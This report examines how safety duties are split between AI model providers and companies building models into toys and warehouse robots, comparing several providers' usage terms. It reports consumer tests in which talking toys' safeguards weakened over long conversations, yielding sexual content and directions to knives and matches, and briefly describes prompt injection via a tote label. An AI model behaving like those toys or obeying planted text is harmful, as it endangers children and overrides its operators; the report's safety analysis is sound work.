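# Dividing safety duties between AI model providers and the companies that build their models into physical devices

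## How a general AI model ends up inside a device, and who does what

A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks and work inside many products. The same model may answer questions on a website, write software and plan a robot's movements. Makers of toys, robots, vehicles and industrial machines have begun to build such models into their products, and many rent or license the model from another company instead of training one. Engineers call the result embodied AI, which *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) defines as AI that perceives, decides and acts through a physical device.

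When a manufacturer builds a general AI model into a device, it shares the work of making that device safe with the model's provider. Manufacturers have always bought parts from other companies, but a data sheet can describe most of what a motor or sensor will do. A general model's behaviour depends on what people say to it or show it, and a data sheet can't list every possible input.

### The chain of companies

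The model provider trains the model and supplies it through an interface or as downloadable weights (the numbers that make up the model). The integrator builds the model into a physical device and is usually also the device's manufacturer. Other companies may come between the provider and the integrator. A cloud reseller runs the model on its own servers and bills customers under its own terms. A fine-tuner trains the model further on its own data to suit a particular job or machine. The parties after the integrator are the seller, the operator who uses the device or puts it to work, and anyone injured if something goes wrong.

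One example is a stuffed bear for children aged three and up, with a microphone, a speaker and a Wi-Fi chip. The bear sends the child's words to a model in a data centre, and the model returns the bear's reply. The integrator makes the bear, an online marketplace sells it, a parent sets it up, and the child is the person at risk.

One example is a warehouse robot, an arm on a wheeled base, that fetches plastic totes from aisles where people also walk. A general model in a data centre plans the steps of each job, and a smaller model on the robot turns each step into movement. The integrator builds and sells the robot, and a logistics company operates it. The person at risk is a worker who has no contract with the model provider or the integrator.

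Toys like the bear are on sale now. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested seven of them for its 2026 holiday report. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), they included FoloToy's Kumma, a $99 teddy bear, and Alilo's Smart AI Bunny, whose chatbot costs $4.99 a month. Futurism reported that an OpenAI model powered FoloToy's bear in 2025. Alilo has advertised its bunny as running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. The Daily Voice article gives brands and prices but does not match toys to models, so a parent reading it cannot tell whose model a toy runs today.

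Robots that run on general models are at an earlier commercial stage. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released a family of robot models in July 2026 and thanked the robot makers Apptronik, Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots as partners (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). A newer version followed on 10 November, and Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, promises better dexterity, reliability and safety. Any developer can use the July planning model, but only early-access partners received the models that move the limbs. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, judges that robots of this kind remain largely at the research, pilot or early commercial stage. The warehouse robot is therefore slightly ahead of the market, unlike the bear, which is already an ordinary consumer product.

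Sellers can also act on safety, and a large marketplace can remove a product faster than most regulators can. In early December 2026, Amazon began pulling AI toys from its store and set up safety checks for new ones. Ulanoff (2026), in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*, compares these checks to the screening Amazon might usually reserve for fire extinguishers and life jackets.

Fine-tuning is a small part of the chain, but it deserves attention because it can greatly change a robot's performance. According to Parada, Google DeepMind's on-board model can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) reports that the success rate on one such robot, the Dexmate, rose from 24.4% to 75.6% as the hours of data per task increased. Whoever chose those examples shaped much of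 what the robot does, and the model provider's tests of the original model provide little evidence of how the adapted model will behave.

### Hosted models and models inside the device

The bear uses a hosted model, so the weights stay on the model provider's or reseller's servers and the device sends a request over the network each time it needs an answer. Other products run the weights on a computer inside the device. This choice determines how much the model provider can do once the product is in someone's home or warehouse.

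| The model provider's power to... | Hosted model | Weights in the device |
|---|---|---|
| See | Requests and replies cross its servers or a reseller's, and it may keep records where contract and privacy law allow | Nothing, unless the device reports back |
| Change | It can alter the model or its filters for all devices at once | It can issue new weights, which somebody must install |
| Switch off | It can close the integrator's account | It can end the licence, but existing copies go on running |

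FoloToy's bear is an example of the last row. In 2025, PIRG tested the bear and found that it discussed sexual fetishes and explained how to light a fire. OpenAI then said it had blocked FoloToy's access to its products, Futurism reported. If the model's weights had been stored inside each bear, ending the licence would not have stopped the toys from talking.

That control has limits, though. The model provider sees only the words that reach its servers, and these may not show whether a four-year-old or an adult is speaking. Dependence on a network also creates hazards. A bear that loses its connection goes quiet, but a robot that loses it while holding a heavy tote needs a safe way to finish or stop. Many robots have to work without network delay or without any internet connection, which is the reason Parada gives for the on-board version. Google DeepMind has kept some control over that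 version by giving it, for now, only to selected testers.

### One command, from microphone to motor

When a worker tells a warehouse robot to bring the blue tote from aisle four to the packing table, the instruction passes through several layers before the robot moves. Different companies can catch faults at each layer.

The process starts with the sensors. Cameras record the scene, a microphone records the request, and gauges in the wheels and joints measure the robot's position. The integrator chooses and mounts these parts, so it can prevent most sensor faults, and the operator can keep the lenses clean and the aisles lit. But the integrator also needs to know what input the model requires. Li and colleagues give the example of a model trained on simulated images at 1080p resolution, which will fail if the real camera delivers only 800 by 600 pixels.

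The planning model comes next. Google DeepMind's version, Gemini Robotics ER 2, accepts text, images, video and audio but returns only text, according to Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview*. It moves the robot through function calls, which are structured requests to run software that the integrator has made available. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that developers declare navigation software or a movement model as "tools", and the planner calls them in turn. For the blue tote, it might call "drive to aisle four", then "grasp", then "drive to packing".

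A bad plan is the fault that the model provider is best placed to prevent, through training and testing, but published scores suggest that others will still have to catch some. The planner was right 57.4% of the time when sorting video frames into five levels of progress through a task. It reached 91.3% accuracy, with an average error of 0.96 seconds, when finding the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring, Hansen and Xu report. A robot driving at 1.5 metres a second covers about 1.4 metres in that time. The test measured video understanding, not braking, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests why an integrator would not want the planner alone to decide when to stop. The integrator can offer the planner a short list of functions and have its own software reject any call that makes no sense, such as a grasp while the base is moving.

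The on-board model then turns "grasp" into numbers that describe movements, and a motion controller turns those numbers into smooth paths and motor currents. The integrator, or the company that sold it the arm, writes the motion controller and can make it reject a path that would hit a shelf. Google DeepMind recommends such controllers in its documentation for the on-board model, along with safety mechanisms specific to the hardware. It also states that it evaluated the model mainly on standing two-armed robots and that the model's current scope excludes the risks of mobile platforms, which include the warehouse robot.

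The independent safety controller sits between all this and the motors, and enforces limits such as speed and force whatever the model outputs. It might cut power when its own laser scanner detects a person within a set distance. Its main advantage is that the integrator, who designs it, can test it without understanding the model. Models can also watch for people, and Hansen and Xu found that theirs halted a humanoid robot when somebody came near. But Google DeepMind warned in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, its safety page for an earlier generation of models, that stopping for people was "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The motors and brakes come last. Their maker and the integrator can prevent faults in them at the start, and the operator can prevent later faults through maintenance.

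A safety controller of this sort does not take the robot's task into account. It will stop an arm that swings too fast at a worker's head, but it will not stop the same arm from gently setting a heavy tote on the edge of a high shelf, even if the tote falls an hour later. Preventing that fall requires a better plan or a narrower job for the robot, so the model provider and the integrator share responsibility for it.

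The bear is a clearer case of the same problem. Its chain from microphone to hosted model to speaker has no equivalent of a speed limit, because no simple measurement separates a harmless sentence from a harmful one. The integrator can write the standing instructions that accompany each request and filter the replies, and the model provider can train the model to refuse. All these defences depend on the meaning of language, and they can weaken together. Daily Voice reports that in PIRG's 2026 tests, the filters on Alilo's bunny and a GoLabs panda became less reliable as conversations went on.

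Engineers may soon merge these layers. Li and colleagues see the industry moving towards end-to-end designs, in which one model handles both perception and planning. These designs compute more efficiently but are harder to interpret and need more testing after development. They also give the integrator fewer places to check what passes between the stages.

### Three kinds of rule

The first rules to apply are private terms, which the integrator accepts when it opens an account or downloads weights. They bind only the parties who agree to them. These terms can forbid certain uses. For example, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) rules out using Google DeepMind's planning model for safety-critical work in which a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. The terms can also depend on where the integrator buys access, since Google sells this model through its developer interface and its enterprise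 cloud platform under separate terms.

Safety regulation applies before a device is sold, and companies cannot waive it by contract. For instance, *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes how the EU Machinery Regulation addresses physical hazards, covering areas from materials to emergency stops. Technical standards, such as ISO 10218 for industrial robots, provide the engineering detail.

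Liability law applies after harm has occurred, when the injured person seeks compensation. It can hold people responsible even if the safety rules hardly apply to them. Under German law, the "keeper" of a highly automated car, roughly its owner, is strictly liable for injuries, even if the keeper did nothing wrong. Perlo and colleagues object that holding the keeper liable overlooks the combined roles of the manufacturer, software updater, operator and owner.

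The word "provider" can refer to different companies. In everyday speech, the provider of an AI model is the company that trained it, but under the EU AI Act, the provider of an AI system is often the integrator, because the integrator puts the finished system on the market under its own name. Google DeepMind refers to the companies that use its planning model as "downstream providers". This report therefore uses "AI Act provider" for the party that carries the main duties for an AI system under that Act, and "model provider" for the company that trained the model.

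### Who knows what, and who should answer for it

The main difficulty is that neither company has all the information needed to make the device safe. The model provider knows how it trained and tested the model, but not the weight of the robot's arm or the width of the aisle where it works. Google DeepMind says it has not tested its models on every make of robot, and it tells customers that safe use is "your responsibility". The integrator knows the robot and its surroundings, but if the provider hosts the model, the integrator sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Having the model's weights is only a limited help, because nobody can tell from billions of numbers what a robot will do in an unfamiliar aisle.

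The obvious remedy is to test the finished device. Only the integrator has that device, so most of the work falls to the company that knows less about the model. Li and colleagues want companies to judge the performance of the complete system, not just the model's scores. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise advised users of its first on-board model to test the end-to-end system and to attack it deliberately at every level.

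Liu proposes a different starting point, that "responsibility must follow control". Liu argues that in a layered industry, upstream companies shape what a machine can do, while the consequences occur downstream, where the machine works. Rules that hold a single firm responsible will tend to fall on the last one in the chain. Liu would instead give each company duties in proportion to the decisions it makes. Model providers would be responsible for capability and behaviour, integrators for how the system fits into real work, and operators for where they put it. This would require records that connect each model version and each integrator's settings to what happened on site. Liu expressly rejects making everyone in the chain jointly liable without distinction.

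This principle seems right for assigning work before an accident, and the path of the blue tote shows that we can often tell who controls a given layer. It is less helpful after an accident. Liu is mainly concerned with jobs and market power, and the paper's warehouse example covers working hours much more closely than injuries. When the tote falls from the high shelf, the model provider could have trained a better planner, the integrator could have barred high shelves, and the operator could have kept people out of the aisle, so all three had some control. The principle suggests how they might divide the compensation among themselves, but the injured worker needs someone to pay it first and cannot be expected to work out which model version was running that afternoon.

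Open weights are an awkward case because a company that publishes its model can no longer monitor it or switch it off. Read literally, Liu's wording would reduce the company's responsibility just when nobody upstream can step in. But the company could still be held responsible under that wording for publishing the weights, since it had full control over that decision.

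## Checking whether the model's terms of use allow the device

An integrator needs to check whether the model provider allows the planned device before designing it, because some conditions of use affect the hardware. For example, a robot that must hold its load safely when the network fails needs suitable brakes, which are hard to add later. For a hosted model, the rules are in the API terms and the usage policy, which lists forbidden uses and conditions on risky ones. For downloaded weights, they are in the licence. When reading these documents, the integrator should consider where the device will work, who will be near it and how it could harm them.

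An integrator that breaks these terms can lose access to the model. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) contrasts usage policies with model cards, descriptions developers publish alongside their models. A card may list unsuitable uses, but it isn't legally binding.

### Anthropic's conditions for machines

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the most detailed rules on hardware. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, captured the current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* on 21 October 2026, and the policy took effect on 12 November. It applies to anyone who sends input to Anthropic's models, including customers who buy access through a cloud reseller and people who use a finished product with Claude inside. The integrator that builds a warehouse robot that uses Claude and the logistics company that runs it therefore both have to comply.

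The conditions cover what Anthropic calls "High-risk Physical Actions". They apply when hardware acts on the model's output without human approval and the hardware, or equipment linked to it, can do any of these things:

1. Move through shared space, for example by driving a vehicle, drone or mobile robot where people may be present.
2. Apply force that could injure someone. This includes arms, lifts, doors and conveyors that could strike or crush a person or drop a load on them.
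3. Control hazardous energy or materials, such as open flames, high voltage, strong lasers or dangerous chemicals.
4. Act on the human body, for example by adjusting a drug dose or moving a surgical instrument.
5. Control safety systems, such as fire suppression, emergency shut-offs or locks that could trap a person.
6. Run industrial processes in which a fault could injure workers or the public, even indirectly through contaminated food or defective products.

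The word "can" in the second item means that it covers a robot arm strong enough to break a wrist, even if the owner only uses it to fold towels.

If the conditions apply, a qualified individual must be able to observe the equipment and stop it at any time. In its rules on professional advice, Anthropic defines a qualified person as someone with the training or experience to evaluate the output, plus a licence where the law requires one. It gives no separate definition for machines. For the warehouse robot, the qualified individual is presumably a shift supervisor who has trained on it, not just anyone who can reach the stop button.

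The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state when that person intervenes, or when it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. Holding a safe state suits an arm that would drop its load if it cut its power. Anthropic may throttle or suspend an account that it suspects of a violation, and the same requirement protects people when that happens, because a robot that gets no answer from a suspended account is in much the same position as one with a broken network.

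The last condition requires the equipment itself, or a controller that works independently of the model's output, to enforce limits on things like speed, force, reach, temperature and operating area. This turns the independent safety controller from good engineering practice into a contractual duty. But Anthropic sets no numbers, so an integrator could choose a speed limit that is far too high, enforce it perfectly and still satisfy this sentence of the policy. The numbers have to come from machinery, vehicle, medical device or workplace safety law, which Anthropic states its conditions do not replace.

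Anthropic adds, in softer language, that users "should" assess what could go wrong and how much control they keep over the model. It mentions prompt injection, in which someone plants text that overrides a model's instructions. In a warehouse, the text could be on a tote label that the robot's camera reads and the planner treats as a command.

Four kinds of use escape the physical conditions:

- consumer and household devices that stay within the manufacturer's built-in safety limits, if the worst possible outcome is discomfort or inconvenience;
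- plans, code or commands that a qualified person reviews before equipment executes them;
- monitoring equipment without controlling it;
- laboratory automation that handles harmless materials inside enclosed instruments.

The household exclusion depends on the worst possible outcome rather than the likely one, so it covers fewer devices than it seems to. A robot vacuum cleaner may not qualify, because it could trip somebody at the top of the stairs.

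Most of this is new. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) limited the company's high-risk requirements to outputs that reach consumers, excluding dealings between businesses. Its examples were legal, financial and employment uses, with no mention of physical devices. Until November 2026, the requirements probably would not have covered a warehouse robot that one company sells to another.

### OpenAI's rule on high-stakes actions

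OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, have no section on hardware. The relevant rule appears in a list that also covers scams and academic dishonesty, and it bars customers from automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review. OpenAI treats an action as high-stakes if it materially affects a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. Its examples of sensitive areas include housing, credit and "product safety components".

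OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) already contained that phrase, but the older rule restricted high-stakes "decisions", while the new one covers "actions". OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes this as a clarification. It may be more than that for a robot maker, because an integrator could previously have argued that a robot lifting a tote was not making a decision about anyone.

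OpenAI does not define "product safety component". On a narrow reading, it is a part whose job is safety, such as software that decides when to trigger an emergency stop. EU law also uses "safety component" for a part whose failure endangers people or property. The planner in a warehouse robot could well meet that definition, because a bad plan can leave a heavy tote on the edge of a shelf. A later section covers what the term means under the EU AI Act. Even the narrow reading wouldn't fully protect the integrator under OpenAI's terms, because OpenAI introduces its list of areas with "such as" and directly names a person's safety as one of the interests.

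A device maker can get a firmer answer by seeking an exception from OpenAI, which may grant one to a specific partner after reviewing the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments. An exception may require written terms, and it covers only the approved partner and use. Permissions already in a customer's agreement remained valid after the November update.

### What human review can mean when a machine acts in milliseconds

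The chip maker NVIDIA reports processing times for GR00T N1.7, its open model for humanoid robots, in the model card. One full pass from camera image to movement commands takes about 28 milliseconds on a data-centre chip and up to 343 on the slowest robot computer tested. On another robot computer, the AGX Thor, the fastest mode takes 94 milliseconds, which is about 10.7 passes a second, or roughly 300,000 in an eight-hour shift. The Thor can complete two passes in the quarter of a second or so that a person needs to react to a signal.

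Nobody can review each movement a robot makes. If OpenAI's "human review" requirement meant reviewing each one, it would forbid any robot that moves by itself in a sensitive area. OpenAI may want that result for some devices, but a person can also review at other points.

One option is for a worker to approve the planner's proposed steps for fetching the tote before the robot moves. This fits OpenAI's wording well, and Anthropic expressly excludes it from its physical conditions if the worker is qualified. But it is slow, because a robot that does forty jobs an hour needs an approval every ninety seconds. Someone who has approved a hundred good plans in a row will also probably stop reading them.

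An engineer could instead review the robot's boundaries, deciding in advance which aisles, loads and functions it may use and letting it act freely within them. A person does exercise judgement this way, but weeks before any action that hurts someone. It is unclear whether OpenAI would accept this as review.

The remaining option is supervision, in which a person watches the machine and can stop it. Anthropic chose this for physical actions and kept prior review for advice and decisions about individuals, such as a diagnosis or a refused loan. A robot can travel more than a metre before anyone presses the stop button, so a supervisor can catch slow mistakes, such as a robot heading for the wrong aisle or stacking totes badly, but the independent safety controller has to catch fast ones. Anthropic asks for both supervision and the controller, and an integrator that wants OpenAI's written approval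 for a robot could reasonably propose the same combination.

### The terms of Google, Meta and NVIDIA

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) contain a "Hardware Safety" section for models that can control robots. The 2024 version had no such section. Customers now agree to operate their hardware safely and "completely at your own risk". The ban on safety-critical work also appears here, with healthcare and transportation as examples, and it covers uses where a malfunction could foreseeably damage property.

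It is unclear how broadly this restriction applies. Almost any robot can damage property, so a strict reading would rule out most of the market. Yet Google also asks customers to "use discretion" before using the models in a production, commercial or public environment, which would be an odd request if all such use were banned. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* exempt Gemini Robotics ER 2.0, the planning model, from the usual testing-only rule for previews when customers use it on the enterprise platform, which also suggests that some such use is allowed. Similarly, Google's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* described an earlier on-board model as "a core component in robotics systems".

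An integrator might argue that its safety controller does the safety-critical work and the model only chooses tasks. That argument is decent for a robot in a fenced cell but weaker for one in an aisle where people walk, because the controller can't prevent a badly placed tote from falling. The warehouse integrator should get a written answer from Google before relying on this reading of the terms.

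Google's terms are much clearer about the talking bear. Customers may not use the interface in any product directed at, or likely to attract, people under 18. In *Question Regarding Age Restrictions for the Gemini API*, masachika asked on Google's cloud forum whether the rule still applied to access through Vertex AI, the enterprise platform's former name, and a reply confirmed that it did. A forum reply doesn't replace the enterprise contract, but a toy maker would need strong evidence to assume that the rule doesn't apply.

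Meta's terms depend on the model. Its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids using the model for activities that present a risk of death or bodily harm, including operating "critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery". Meta used the same words for Llama 3, and its licence for Llama 3.2 requires users to follow the policy. The clause doesn't specify how heavy a machine must be to count. A forklift surely counts, and a mobile robot that lifts 15-kilogram totes might.

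Meta's newer Muse Glimmer, by contrast, is released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that places no restrictions on the field of use. *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (Hugging Face, 2026) describes a model with 30 billion parameters that accepts images, calls software tools and runs on local computers, so an integrator could plausibly use it as a planner. *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (Willison, 2026) welcomes the licence as a step up from the "janky Llama licenses of old". *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) quotes Amanda Brock, head of the industry body OpenUK, who also finds no commercial restrictions. However, the hosting company Baseten mentions a usage policy alongside the licence, so an integrator should check the files that come with the weights. Chinese developers use Apache 2.0 too. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models under it in 2025,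 so a robot maker can likewise use them in any field, and the licence sets no safety conditions.

NVIDIA markets its robot model, GR00T N1.7, for the kind of work in the warehouse example. The launch post offers a commercial licence for production use in material handling, packaging and inspection (NVIDIA, 2026). Under the model card, users are responsible for safe integration, including guardrails and other safety mechanisms. The card names the NVIDIA Open Model License. Under the October 2025 version of that licence, a user's rights end automatically if the user disables or weakens a safety guardrail in the model without adding a similar one that suits the use (NVIDIA, 2025). Users must also follow NVIDIA's separate Trustworthy AI terms.

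The guardrail clause is clear for a chatbot that refuses dangerous requests, but less clear for a model that turns images into motor commands, which may have no refusals to remove. An integrator that fine-tunes a model that does refuse some requests should still test those refusals before and after, because the clause covers reducing a guardrail's effectiveness and makes no exception for accidents.

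NVIDIA (2026) dropped the clause from a newer licence, the Open Model Agreement of April 2026, which contains no restrictions on use and is irrevocable except under a rule on patent and copyright lawsuits. Both licences require the user to cover NVIDIA against claims from third parties, as discussed in the section on supply agreements.

An integrator using open weights can easily read the wrong licence. hrayo712 pointed out in *License not Apache 2.0 ?* that the GitHub page for GR00T N1.7 listed Apache 2.0 while the model card listed NVIDIA's own licence. A code licence and a weights licence can differ, and the robot needs both. The terms can also depend on where the integrator gets the model. NVIDIA offers Muse Glimmer through a trial service under its own trial terms and the Open Model Agreement, although the base model remains under Apache 2.0. The integrator should keep a dated copy of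 the licence for the exact version it downloaded and a record of where it got that version.

| Terms | Forbids | Requires | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, hosted | Putting weapons on robots or drones | A person able to watch and stop the machine; a safe state on lost connection; independently enforced limits | The limits themselves; who is qualified; whether remote supervision is enough |
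| OpenAI, hosted | Automating high-stakes actions without human review, including in product safety components | Human review, or an approved exception | What counts as review or as a safety component |
| Google, hosted | Safety-critical use of robot models; products likely to attract under-18s | Safe operation at the customer's own risk | Whether ordinary work near people is safety-critical |
| Meta, Llama weights | Dangerous uses, including operating transport or heavy machinery | Compliance with the usage policy | Which machines are heavy |
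| NVIDIA, 2025 licence | Weakening a guardrail without a similar replacement | Compliance with the Trustworthy AI terms | Physical safeguards |
| NVIDIA, 2026 agreement | No particular use | Passing on the licence and notices | Physical safeguards |
| Apache 2.0 (Muse Glimmer, Qwen3) | No particular use | Passing on the licence and notices | Physical safeguards |

### The bear under Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms

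The bear has no motors, so none of Anthropic's six physical categories applies to it, but the company's rules on content and children do. Anthropic explained in *Updating our Usage Policy* that it bars under-18s from its own consumer services but sees a case for some products that serve them. Under the current policy, a company that builds such a product must follow Anthropic's additional guidelines for minors and all applicable laws. Anthropic prohibits sexual content and the promotion of self-harm for every customer.

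Anthropic also requires consumer chatbots to disclose that they are AI, either at the start of each session or in the product's interface. A teddy bear has no screen, and a three-year-old couldn't read a written notice. The integrator would probably have to program the bear to say it is an AI at the start of each session, and repeat the disclosure for the parent in the set-up app.

Some of the other rules are easy to miss. Anthropic's policy treats interpreting someone's symptoms to triage them as a high-risk medical recommendation, which a qualified person must review before the individual receives it. No toy company will keep a nurse on standby for this, so if a child tells the bear that her stomach hurts, the bear has to send her to an adult. Anthropic also bans systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, so a bear that listens for sadness in a child's voice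 may break this rule. The ban is part of a section on surveillance, which allows analysis that people have agreed to but doesn't specify whether a parent can agree for a child.

If a later version of the bear could switch on a heater or lock a bedroom door, the physical conditions might apply to it because of the linked equipment.

OpenAI does not forbid toys for young children as such, but it does forbid exposing minors to age-inappropriate sexual, violent or self-harm content, and promoting dangerous challenges to them. Its ban on inferring emotions covers only workplaces and educational settings, so the bear might be allowed to infer a child's emotions in a bedroom but not in a nursery school. OpenAI also requires companies that give third parties direct access to its models to get approval, but a product doesn't need approval merely because a model powers its features. On paper, a bear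 that stays within these rules is allowed, but whether it does depends on what it says, which the integrator can't know in advance.

### The warehouse robot under the same terms

If Claude plans the warehouse robot's jobs and the robot acts without approval, the robot falls under at least two of Anthropic's categories, because it moves where people walk and its arm could hit someone or drop a load on them. The integrator is the natural party to build the stop function, the safe state and the independent limits. The logistics company supplies the qualified person, because the integrator has nobody in the building. If the integrator doesn't tell its customer that the policy requires this person, the robot will probably violate the policy from its first day of use.

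The limits can also prevent accidents other than collisions. Anthropic's list includes reach and operating area, so the integrator could program the controller to keep the arm below the high shelves. That would keep the tote from falling off a high shelf, but the robot could use only part of the warehouse.

The terms are harder to apply to a robot that uses two models. Suppose Claude writes the plans, a supervisor approves each one, and an on-board model from another company turns them into movement. Anthropic's exclusion for reviewed commands then applies to the plans. But the on-board model produces the movements that might hit someone, and if its weights are under Apache 2.0, no usage policy requires a supervisor or a speed limit at that stage.

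When the connection is lost, Anthropic's wording requires the equipment to stop or hold a safe state. The integrator may want the on-board model to finish delivering a tote instead, which could be safer than leaving the robot in the middle of an aisle, but finishing the delivery is neither stopping nor holding a safe state. Lowering the tote and parking at the side is easier to defend as a way of reaching a safe state, though the integrator should confirm that this is allowed.

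A robot maker might want to train a small on-board planner on logs from the hosted one, so that the robot depends less on the network. Anthropic forbids using outputs to train any AI model without its permission. OpenAI forbids it for models intended as substitutes for its own, and a planner that takes over from the hosted one looks very much like a substitute. Both companies have commercial reasons for these rules, and OpenAI also gives the safety reason that training on outputs can transfer a capability without its safeguards. However, the rules can also prevent a robot from having a better fallback when the network fails.

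Under OpenAI's policy, the integrator needs to know whether the robot performs high-stakes actions without human review. The robot can materially affect the safety of anyone in the aisle, so the integrator should assume that its actions are high-stakes and unreviewed unless somebody reviews the plans. The integrator needs OpenAI's written agreement to rely on supervision or preset boundaries.

### A robot working alone at night

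It isn't obvious whether Anthropic's conditions still apply when a warehouse robot refills shelves at night, after the last worker has left and the doors are locked. The shared-space category covers places where people "may be present", and the force category covers machinery capable of hurting a person nearby. Locking the building makes it less likely that anyone will be present or get hurt, but a guard or a cleaner may have a key. If door sensors cut power to the robot whenever someone entered, the integrator would have a good argument that the robot was not working in shared space. Without such sensors, the integrator should assume that the conditions apply.

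In that case a qualified individual must be "able to observe" the equipment and to stop it at any time. A supervisor on the floor meets this requirement. A supervisor in a control room elsewhere, with live video and a stop button for each robot, probably does too, since Anthropic doesn't require the person to be on site. An engineer asleep at home with an alert app on her phone probably doesn't, because she can't observe or stop the robot until she wakes up, and the requirement applies "at any time". The policy doesn't limit how many robots one person can supervise, so it's unclear whether someone watching forty at once would meet the requirement.

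Remote supervision also adds a second network link. The supervisor's video can freeze while the robot is still connected to Anthropic's servers. Anthropic requires a safe state when the server connection fails and doesn't mention the supervisor's link, but a supervisor who can't see or stop the robot no longer satisfies the basic condition. The integrator should therefore make the robot stop when either link fails.

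OpenAI's rule is harder to meet at night because there may be nobody to review anything. A worker could review and approve the night's jobs before going home, but nobody would review the changes the planner makes when an aisle is blocked or a tote is in the wrong place. The integrator could program the robot to leave jobs that need such changes for the morning, which fits the rule better but gives up much of the benefit of using a general model.

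### Whether usage policies are a good place for safety rules

The main arguments for such conditions are their reach and speed. One policy applies to every customer of a hosted model, including those who buy through a reseller and those in countries with weak rules on machinery. A company can also change its policy faster than a parliament can change a law. Anthropic went from a high-risk list that didn't mention machines to six categories of physical action in about fifteen months. The conditions also add little work for a careful robot maker, which would include an emergency stop and independent limits anyway. Engineers at a less careful company can point to the contract when a manager wants to leave out these safeguards.

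Usage policies are hard to enforce on robots. A model provider that hosts the robot's planner sees a request to drive to aisle four, but not whether a supervisor is watching, whether the laser scanner works or even whether the robot is real or simulated. Anthropic monitors use and may warn, limit or suspend customers, but evidence that a customer broke its hardware rules will mostly be in the warehouse. The bear is easier to monitor because the harm is in its words, which pass through the provider's servers. Usage policies are therefore likely to work better for talking toys than for robots, although Anthropic wrote its most detailed hardware rules for machines like the robot.

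Outsiders have had little information about how well enforcement works. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them. Those figures are from April 2024, and practices have changed since. For example, OpenAI now offers an appeal. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI asks in its policy for proof, such as a test report on the safety controller, before a robot starts work.

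Short notice of policy changes is a problem for hardware makers. ConductAtlas captured Anthropic's new text 22 days before it took effect, and OpenAI dated its changes 30 days ahead. Anthropic offers to email customers when its policy changes, which helps, but a robot maker can't refit the brakes on five hundred machines in the three weeks a software company might need to rewrite a prompt. Some providers change their terms less often. As of 21 October 2026, ConductAtlas had recorded no change to Google's terms of 23 March since it began tracking them. An integrator can reduce the risk by building to the strictest current policy, which for moving machines is probably Anthropic's, and by negotiating a longer transition in its supply agreement.

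Open weights raise the most serious objection. Nobody can recall published weights, so conditions such as Meta's for Llama are hard to enforce, and under an irrevocable licence the provider generally can't withdraw permission either. Recent releases have also moved towards fewer conditions, as Muse Glimmer and NVIDIA's 2026 agreement show. Strict terms for hosted models could push the least careful companies towards open weights. An integrator that doesn't want to pay for a night supervisor can download a model under Apache 2.0 and run the same robot unsupervised, with only safety regulation and the threat of liability to deter it.

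## How model providers vet and police device makers, as talking toys show

OpenAI once reviewed developers' applications before launch and could refuse them. In November 2022, according to the change log in its usage policies, it stopped requiring developers to register their applications and turned to monitoring for violations instead. A toy maker can now start selling without that review, and OpenAI learns of a problem only if it spots it in the toy's traffic or someone else reports it.

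Monitoring suits a lot of software because a developer can fix a bad writing assistant within hours, and few users will come to harm in the meantime. It suits toys less well, because the first person to encounter a fault may be three years old and unable to report it. Toys are also the easiest devices for testing the model providers' rules, because a consumer group or a journalist can buy one for about $100 and ask it anything.

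### What Kumma said, and on whose model

PIRG bought four chatbot toys for its holiday report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), but could fully test only three because the fourth, a $97 plastic robot, couldn't hold an internet connection. The three were a $99 stuffed rocket from the US company Curio, FoloToy's bear Kumma, and Miko 3, a $199 robot on wheels with a screen for a face. The researchers asked the toys about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence, first in short exchanges and then in conversations that lasted from ten minutes to an hour.

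Early in a conversation, all three toys tended to dodge questions about sex and drugs or refer the user to an adult, although Kumma often gave some information first. In longer conversations, Kumma's safeguards failed. Once a researcher had mentioned a sexual topic, the bear described it in growing detail, asked about the user's own preferences and brought up further topics itself. Murray and colleagues concede that a child is unlikely to ask such questions in the same way. Kumma also told the researchers where to find knives, pills and matches, which is more worrying for ordinary play because any curious four-year-old might ask where those things are.

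Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but FoloToy let owners choose another model through a web page. The sexual conversations took place on GPT-4o. The step-by-step instructions for lighting a match came from a model made by the French company Mistral, so OpenAI's rules and monitoring did not apply to that answer. A device maker that can switch models this easily can keep operating after one provider cuts it off.

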